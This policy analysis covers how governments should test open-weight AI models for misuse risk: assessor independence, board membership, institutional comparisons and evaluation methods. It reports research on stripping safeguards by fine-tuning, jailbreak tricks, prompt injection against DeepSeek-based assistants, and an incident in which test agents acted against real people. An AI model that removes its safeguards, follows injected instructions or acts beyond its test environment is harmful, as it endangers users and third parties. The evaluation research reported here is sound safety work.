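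Some of the sharpest criticism of this secrecy comes from people who usually oppose regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that officials may need to classify the test, but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works", as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that the purpose of an evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, which a secret evaluation can't do. These are good arguments for a more open assessor, especially for open models, since outsiders could repeat its unclassified tests.

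The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. The administration does not seem to have confirmed this. Without a published definition of the frontier, a developer such as Amazon couldn't tell whether its next open model would be included.

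### Evidence that would weaken each side

The case against restrictions would be much weaker if investigators traced a series of successful attacks to open models and found that the attackers had first lost access to closed ones. Researchers could look for similar evidence in biology with a controlled trial. One group of novices would get search engines and closed models, and a second group would get the same tools plus an open model without safeguards. Both would attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. If the second group did much better, the trial would show that the open model adds risk, while similar results would strengthen the case made by the signers of the July letter.

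The case for a permanent assessor would be weaker if nobody acted on its reports. If it tested 30 open models over three years and no developer fixed a model, no clinic repaired a system and no official changed a decision because of the results, the government would have done more good by spending the money directly on clinics' defences. The case would also be weaker if the assessor's scores failed to predict which models criminals went on to use, or if small developers stopped publishing models because of the cost of the tests. To find out, the assessor would have to record from the start who used each report and what they did in response.

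## Who should sit on the body, fund it and control it

Officials, clinics and developers will act on an assessor's reports only if they trust the people who wrote them. Most of the people who know enough to test a frontier model have some stake in the result, and a body that excluded them all would have hardly anyone left to run its tests. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry.

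A sensible compromise is to let interested parties supply facts and criticise methods, but reserve the testing and most of the votes for people who gain nothing from the results. The last column of the table follows this principle.

| Group | What it knows | What may bias it | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of open models | Training data, known faults, release plans | They want a quick, favourable result | Consulted; no vote |
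| Developers of closed models | How new abilities arise, and how people misuse them | They lose customers to free rivals | Advise on methods; no vote |
| Cloud and hosting firms | Which models people download and run | They earn money when people use open models | Consulted; supply data |
| Safety researchers | How to remove safeguards and draw out hidden abilities | Grants, former employers, past predictions | Test and vote |
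| Biology and cybersecurity specialists | Which steps of an attack are hard | They may overrate dangers in their own field | Test and vote |
| Regulators | Which remedies the law allows | They want to defend earlier decisions | Advise; no vote |
| Security agencies | What attackers want and where they are stuck | They prefer secrecy | Advise and run classified tests; no vote |
| Open-source community | How people alter models after release | Many members oppose any restriction | Advise; perhaps one vote |

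### What each group knows and wants

Developers of open models have information that nobody else has, such as what the training data contained. The body should be able to question them and let them correct factual errors in a draft, but if they had a vote, they would be judging their own products. Makers of closed models have an interest in harsh findings about open models, which compete with theirs.

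Many companies have several interests. Amazon, for instance, publishes an open model and also rents out computers for running other companies' models. Suppose a nine-member board has four company seats, held by Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and must vote on a new open model from Meta. Meta has to stand aside. But Anthropic sells a competing model, and Amazon and Hugging Face could profit from hosting Meta's, so they should stand aside too. Similar conflicts would arise with nearly every important open model, so in practice only the other five members would vote. It would be simpler to appoint only those five and let the companies advise.

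Companies that host models have data that testing can't produce, such as which derivative models people download. Getting that data is more important to the body than having the companies as voting members.

Safety researchers know how to find abilities that a quick test would miss, but many depend on AI companies. Hatheway praises the evaluations of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and notes that these companies give it computing credits and early access to models. Other researchers have built careers on predicting catastrophe or dismissing it. Since all experts have opinions, the body can balance them by appointing people who disagree with one another.

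The body should include specialists in the fields where open-source AI could cause harm. A virologist can tell whether a model's answer gets an amateur past the step where most fail, which an AI researcher might miss. Someone who runs a hospital's computer network knows how long it takes to install a security fix. Some of these specialists also sell protection against the dangers they describe, so they should vote alongside people from other fields.

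A regulator that has already approved a model will be reluctant to hear that it is dangerous. Security agencies have reasons for secrecy other than safety. If a model finds an unknown flaw in common software, an intelligence agency may want to use the flaw against foreign targets before anyone repairs it. Security agencies should therefore have no veto over what the body publishes.

The open-source community is the hardest group to represent, because nobody can speak for all 13 million users of Hugging Face, and a company that offers to do so has its own business to protect. But community members see benefits that testers looking for danger tend to overlook, and Hassabis would give the community seats on the board he proposes. One vote for an independent programmer who maintains open models and earns nothing from selling them would probably be enough to ensure that those benefits are considered.

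### Four bodies compared

The British and American governments launched the first two AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts. UK AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. The government founded it without an act of Parliament, and companies voluntarily let it test unreleased models. Ministers can change its mandate, and in February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. It has nevertheless survived a change of governing party, hired more than 100 technical staff and kept publishing detailed results. Its budget is about eight times that of the US centre, according to ABC News.

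China took a different approach in February 2025 with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in talks abroad, including with other countries' institutes, and to advise the government. It did not appear to test models itself, though several members did. The coalition also let the government avoid choosing one member as the national champion. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear, and DigiChina found no announced director.

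A coalition pools expertise cheaply, but its members also bring their own interests. One member is an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, and Singer and colleagues suspect that it may be there to balance the safety experts. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, which provides the association's address and telephone number. The Shanghai laboratory publishes open-weight models. If CnAISDA ever began testing, it would have to decide whether to let Tsinghua's scholars assess Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and let the laboratory assess rivals to its own models.

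The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has dealt with such conflicts for half a century. Congress originally placed it within the Department of Transportation, but removed it through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 because investigators may have to criticise the department, which regulates airlines. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must have technical qualifications.

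The NTSB gets expertise from companies without giving them a vote. After a crash, the airline and the manufacturer join the investigation as "parties". Their engineers help establish the facts, and the companies can propose conclusions, but only the board's staff analyse the evidence and only its members vote. A party that breaks the rules can lose its privileges. In June 2024 the board stopped giving Boeing information from the investigation of a blown-out door panel, after the company discussed the case with reporters.

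The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the law requires the Transportation Secretary to answer them in writing within 90 days, so officials have to give reasons for ignoring one. An AI assessor could work under the same two rules. However, an assessor that wants a model's weights before release has much less leverage than the NTSB, which usually starts after an accident, when the facts are public and the company has little choice but to help.

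| Body | Legal basis | Yearly budget | Staff | Members | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Commerce Department decision | $10 million | Very few | Government staff | Guides and some model assessments |
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Government staff, many from industry and universities | Regular test results and research |
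| CnAISDA | Unclear | None announced | Ten listed experts at its launch | Eight research institutions | Very little at its launch |
| NTSB | Act of Congress | About $140 million in 2024 | About 400 | Five-member board and government investigators | Full accident reports, with members' dissents |

### The US centre under three names

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in a Commerce Department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre became industry's "primary point of contact" within the government but stayed inside NIST, according to NIST slides (2025).

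Observers disagree about how much this changed the institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw its core mission continuing under a new name. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) writes that the institute was "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years.

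The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page supports MacKenzie on testing, since the centre still evaluates dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. But the same staff must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. An official who defends American companies abroad will find it awkward to publish a damning report on one of them at home. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974.

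The centre took its present name after President Trump ordered the government on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). This latest renaming seems to have changed only the vocabulary, as the centre's mandate reads much as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) writes that Burns was already four days into the job, and that many people blame the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after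 three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his own job, a department spokesperson told CyberScoop.

Burns's career is an example of the conflict between expertise and independence. Federal ethics rules generally require officials to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. That would have covered a test of Claude but probably not a report on GLM-5.3, even though a harsh report on a free rival would also help Anthropic. An assessor of open models needs a wider rule. It could require senior staff to sell any shares in AI companies and publicly declare their past employers, without excluding people who know how the newest models work.

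The centre's publications also became a political issue. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. In a letter from his office (2026), Republican Senator Budd praised the centre for comparing Chinese models with American ones "in a public fashion". Khanna, a Democrat, asked in August why it had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship.

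### Informal reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

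On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

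The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

The claim about reporting lines is fairly well supported. The Associated Press relied on two former officials who asked not to be named, but The Information had spoken to a White House official and a senior Commerce official, who described much the same arrangement. Neither account includes evidence that anyone changed a finding.

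The centre has published some work since the reported pause. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the reported pause, and the centre's assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came later. All three are Chinese open-weight models, so people who follow open models may have lost less than the Associated Press's account suggests. But officials who can pause reports can also choose which ones to publish, and they have an obvious political reason to prefer reports on Chinese models.

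The centre has never been independent of the government, because it has always belonged to a department whose head the president can dismiss. Its officials now answer to people who also shape the president's AI policy, and because this arrangement is informal, it is harder for Congress to find out who gave which instruction.

### Permanence by statute and by custom

The Commerce Department set up the centre without a statute, so officials could rename it, add duties, pause its reports and change its managers without a vote in Congress, and lawmakers could only write letters afterwards. A statute could have fixed whom the centre reports to and required it to publish its reports.

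A body can do well without a statute. UK AISI began by ministerial decision, and it has grown because successive governments supported and funded it. A statute has limits too. The law lets a president remove NTSB members for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court. The board continued to investigate accidents and publish reports. These few cases suggest that custom protects a body while the government supports it, and that a statute protects a body's work better than it protects its leaders.

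### Safeguards and what they cost

Fixed terms make it harder for a government to replace people whose findings it dislikes, but short terms give less protection. On a five-member board with five-year terms and one vacancy a year, a president can appoint a majority within three years. With ten-year terms and a vacancy every two years, a president normally appoints only two members in four years. However, an expert who joined in 2026 would still be voting in 2035, on models very different from today's. Long terms therefore suit board members who check that the process is fair, while testers need shorter contracts so that the body can keep hiring people with recent experience.

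Publishing dissents protects members who lose a vote and lets readers see who disagreed and why. Suppose a board decides by five votes to two that a new open model adds little biological risk, and the two who disagree are its only biologists. Readers who see only the conclusion won't know that both biologists rejected it. NTSB members can attach dissenting statements to accident reports. A developer might quote a lone dissenter to discredit the other members, so a dissent should include its evidence as well as its conclusion.

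A body with access to classified knowledge is usually less open. The centre leads unclassified evaluations and works with defence and intelligence agencies on methods. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave leading roles in the deployment of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Little information has come out since. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents on its testing framework, despite an agreement it reached in September with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

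If the public can't rely on getting documents by request, the law should require the assessor to publish each report within a set time, such as 30 days after finishing a test. Security agencies could remove dangerous details but not change the conclusion, and the published version would mark each cut. Criminals could use a report that names the best open model for hacking to choose which one to download, but they can already learn roughly the same thing from public rankings, and clinics need the warning.

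Independence can also reduce an assessor's influence. If a test shows that a new open model can break into hospital networks, the White House can get several departments to respond within days, while an institute without close ties to it may struggle to get a meeting. The Federation of American Scientists recognised this when it proposed making the director of CAISI+ the president's principal adviser on AI risks. One of its programme managers, Caroline Siegel Singh, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. The two positions are compatible if the law defines the director's access to the president and requires each report to be sent to Congress on the day the president receives it. The body should also keep a record of every change that an official requests.

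The simplest way to control an assessor is through its budget. The House science committee's bill would authorise funding for the centre until 2032, but Congress would still decide each year how much to provide. Some agencies have safer funding, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can draw money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. That protection does little good if the agency's head doesn't want to spend the money, and in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to take the next instalment.

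Wallsten proposes a stronger protection, an irrevocable endowment, because a funder who can't take the money back can't use it to influence the research. The proposed institute would have about 14 scholars and cost roughly $12 million a year. It would study AI governance but not test models. If it spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $300 million. At the same rate, CAISI+, which would cost $67–155 million a year to run, would need between $1.7 billion and $3.9 billion. Congress is unlikely to hand over that much at once, especially to a body it could no longer control through the budget. A small endowed panel that repeats some of the assessor's tests of open models and publishes any disagreement would be much easier to afford.

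## What an assessment of an open model has to measure

Even an independent, well-funded assessor can misjudge an open model if it uses tests designed for closed services. In 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it with long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the model scored zero because it refused to answer. The company's researchers then trained a copy further, and it scored higher than the roughly 20% they estimated human experts would score (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

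The zero describes only how an open model behaves when nobody has altered it. It would have been useful for assessing a closed service, because customers can reach only the version that refuses, though they sometimes trick it. An assessor of an open model also has to find out what a capable user could turn it into, and track the altered versions that people share.

### Choosing a threat

Before testing, the assessor has to decide which attackers it is worried about. Wallace and colleagues imagined one who understands AI, can collect specialist training material and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. A state-backed group might fit that description, but a lone extremist would more likely download a version that someone else had already altered.

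Sometimes the victim is the model's user. A model that reads a clinic's email may follow malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. In September 2025 CAISI, as the US centre was then called, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. Assistants built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek assistants sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. This should worry a clinic that wants to use the model, but it is weak evidence of how much the model would help a criminal attack the clinic.

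A threat scenario should be specific enough that it could be proven wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. An assessor could write, for example, that a ransomware group without a specialist will use the model to break into clinics that are more than a week behind on security updates. Testers would then know what to simulate, and readers could see what the assessment leaves out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for instance, focused on cybersecurity, so readers can't use it to judge the model's dangers in biology.

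### The model as published

Most users will never alter a model, so the published version still needs testing. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers they controlled. Z.ai's own service might have behaved differently, especially in tests of safeguards. The staff also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly.

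GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A test of only openly malicious requests would have made the model's safeguards look much stronger than they are.

In the DeepSeek comparison, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This difference matters for casual misuse, but much less for a determined attacker, who can remove an open model's safeguards altogether. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

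The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, looked more closely at what models produce. In November 2025 it published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium and three low, and called the remaining model's risk "controllable".

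Checking whether the code works is better than counting refusals, because a model can agree to help and then produce something useless. But the 32.7% figure doesn't measure marginal risk. To measure that, CAICT would also need to know how often the same people succeed with a search engine or an older model.

### How hard the safeguards are to remove

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), any model's safeguards will fail given enough further training. An assessor should therefore measure how much money, time and skill it takes to remove them. People who invent safeguards often report that their safeguards withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. When other researchers have tried to break them, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights.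 A step can use many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is a good reason to have safeguards tested by people who didn't invent them.

The most encouraging result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at EleutherAI and UK AISI tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them they first removed documents that mentioned sensitive biology. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the total. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions related to biological threats and about as well on other subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could.

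In absolute terms this is a modest barrier. The training took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which comes to about $136 at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour. An assessor who counted only computing costs would miss the training material, which could be a bigger obstacle. The text and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from an earlier project had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

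Another weakness of filtering is that a filtered model could still use the information in a relevant passage when testers gave it one. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, but a novice may need more help understanding the passage than finding it. None of the safeguards they tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

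The experiment tested small models with multiple-choice questions, which can mislead. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original set of biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A laboratory that used the original set might credit a model with knowledge it didn't have.

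Results for other models have been less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related text in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering removed the targeted ability from specialised protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training could sometimes bring the removed ability back. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason their weights are safe to publish. An assessor should test the particular model before accepting this, because the outcome seems to depend on what the developer removed and how thoroughly.

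### What a skilled attacker could make of it

Testing for the worst case means training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measuring what it can do. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know before it published the weights whether an attacker could train the model to reach the danger level that OpenAI's rules call "High", and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat.

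Wallace and colleagues trained one copy of the model for biology and another for hacking, using OpenAI's best internal methods. For the biology copy, they added specialist material and practice in searching the web. They also trained copies to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability.

The copy of gpt-oss altered for biology improved on many tests but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average across these, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web access.

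The copy of gpt-oss trained for hacking practised on 264 challenges from security competitions and barely improved. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. The same score can be worrying in one scenario and harmless in another. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but doing so on a clinic's live network would probably set off alarms.

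OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released the model. The hacking results are now badly out of date, since open models released in 2026 can build working attacks. The method is still the best public example of a worst-case test, although OpenAI ran it on a model it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the danger because their training sets were small and their tools simple.

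Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, including families from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found tests of what happens when someone alters the model to cause harm only in the gpt-oss documents. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Testing also has no standard procedure, so a developer could build a superficial safeguard that passes its own chosen test but fails a slightly different one.

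### Comparing a model with what people already have

To measure marginal risk, testers have to run the same tests on models that people can already use, and how they prepare those models can change the result. Wallace and colleagues compared their specially trained gpt-oss with other open models without that training. This overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to those models, so the finding that it added little risk in biology is, if anything, cautious.

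The comparison with closed models has the opposite bias. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. If tricking the public version is difficult in practice, attackers have less help than this comparison assumes, and the open model adds more than it shows. An assessor should probably report comparisons with the closed model both as customers get it and with its safeguards off.

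The choice of test can also change the result. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and found that it improved on earlier open models. The two cybersecurity tests produced different results.

| Model | CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws in websites) | Cybench (security competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
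| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |

On CVE-Bench, the new model beat the best earlier open model in the table by 8.3 points. On Cybench, it was 9.5 points behind gpt-oss, which anyone could already download. An assessor who ran only one of these tests could have reported a clear increase in what open models can do or no increase, depending on the test. The threat scenario helps decide which result matters more, because a group that breaks into clinics through their websites has more use for the skill CVE-Bench measures.

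Developers can also choose tests that suit their model. DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro level with closed models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) fixed its set of tests before seeing any results and included some that weren't public. It found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. By CAISI's measure, defenders had about six more months to prepare than DeepSeek's results suggested.

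### Why a score is not a risk

CAISI combines its results with a method from the design of school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

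This statement is precise about tasks but doesn't cover attackers or clinics. In an invented example, one open model completes 30% of attacks on a simulated network but needs expensive hardware, so only 20 criminal groups use it. A second open model completes 15% but runs on a laptop, and 200 groups use it. Each group attacks ten clinics, and real defences stop nine out of ten attacks that would have worked in the simulation.

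- First model: 20 × 10 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 6 break-ins
- Second model: 200 × 10 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 30 break-ins

Suppose one model is used in 6 break-ins, and a second model with half its test score is used in 30. The second does five times as much harm. But if the groups using it could have managed 26 of those break-ins with older tools, it adds only 4. If none of the first model's 6 could have been done with older tools, the first model is the more dangerous release, even though neither test score has changed.

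None of the American evaluations of DeepSeek or Kimi K2 Thinking includes this kind of calculation for misuse. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covers ability, censorship and downloads. CAICT assigns risk grades, but bases them on how the models behave, so its "high risk" is closer to "weak safeguards and working attack code" than to an estimate of harm. OpenAI went further by naming an attacker and a threshold, but Wallace and colleagues write that they didn't aim to determine risk conclusively, and that scores leave out factors such as how easy a model is to run. They share NTIA's concern that small increases in risk add up, and want developers to consider the total risk too.

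The missing numbers are hard to get, so an assessor will have to estimate some of them. The assessor should publish a range and state which assumption matters most. In the example above, that would be how many groups use each model.

### Derivatives and monitoring after release

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC at West Point, describes a pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark on terrorist misuse. The pilot found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models that people had altered to stop them refusing requests. The article also argues that guardrails are the fairest basis for holding an AI model to account. That makes sense for a closed service, but judging an open model this way would reward safeguards that are removed from the versions terrorists are most likely to choose.

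Nobody can test every derivative, but a good worst-case test of the original model makes most of those tests unnecessary. If the assessor has spent a million dollars making a copy of GLM-5.3 as good at hacking as possible, a hobbyist's version is unlikely to be more dangerous. The assessor can concentrate on derivatives that might be more capable than its own copy, such as those that combine several models or were trained on specialist material the assessor didn't have. A derivative that beats the worst-case score would be a reason to test the original again.

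The assessor first has to recognise that a model is derived from another. Researchers can sometimes tell this from the model's weights, but mapping all of Hugging Face with present methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Hidden marks in a model's output can also help identify it, but they can become undetectable after someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. The ten technical reports that Casper and colleagues read didn't mention either technique.

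Download counts are easier to collect. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. An assessor can use these figures to decide which models to test first, but they don't measure what people do with the models, and a single download may serve a whole criminal group.

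An assessor needs evidence of harm from the police and security companies. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report about criminals who prepared a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that the criminals had developed the attack with AI assistance. RUSI wants the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use becomes routine. If investigators recorded which models they found on suspects' computers, an assessor could check whether it had warned about the right models.

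Some monitoring can begin before the weights are public. When a developer first offers a model as a service, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the developer can see how people try to use it and share what it learns with the assessor. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release, but none of the ten reports described one.

### Which parts need a national body

| Work | Who could do it |
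|---|---|
| Choosing threat scenarios | A national body, with outside specialists |
| Testing the published model | Any competent laboratory |
| Developing ways to measure how long safeguards last | Universities and non-profits |
| Worst-case training in biology or hacking | A national body, or the developer with independent checks |
| Comparing a model with existing ones | Any laboratory that repeats the same tests |
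| Finding and tracking derivatives | Hosting sites and researchers |
| Linking models to crimes | A national body working with the police |

Private laboratories already do much of the routine testing. On 1 December 2026, a company that ranks AI models launched an index of how well the models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own. A national body would add little by building another index like this.

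Worst-case training is expensive. A test that matched the attacker OpenAI imagined would need at least $1 million of computing, a tenth of the US centre's yearly budget in mid-2025. It also creates a security problem, because a copy trained to help with biological weapons is a new and more dangerous model that nobody else has. OpenAI kept its altered copies private. An assessor would need a secure site for its own altered copies and a rule about when to delete them.

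Tests of hacking skill can be dangerous even when nobody steals anything. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, after limiting the agents' internet access and adding live monitoring. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. A small laboratory would struggle to get such help, but the accident shows that a national body can also make serious mistakes.

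## Why test results from different developers do not compare

To judge what a new open model adds, an assessor has to compare its results with those of other models, which were often tested by other people. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how hard this is. In July 2026, British and American government testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack challenges, and the gap to the frontier on such tasks might be shrinking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the views of two people with private security tests. One found the model similar to GPT-5.5, and the other found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most tests. All four findings could be right, because the testers gave the model different tasks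 under different conditions.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. According to TechInformed, the score measures progress through 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

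| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| V8 flaws the model used to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The official text rounds the two Chinese models' scores to 24% and 32%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the more exact figures from the charts. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

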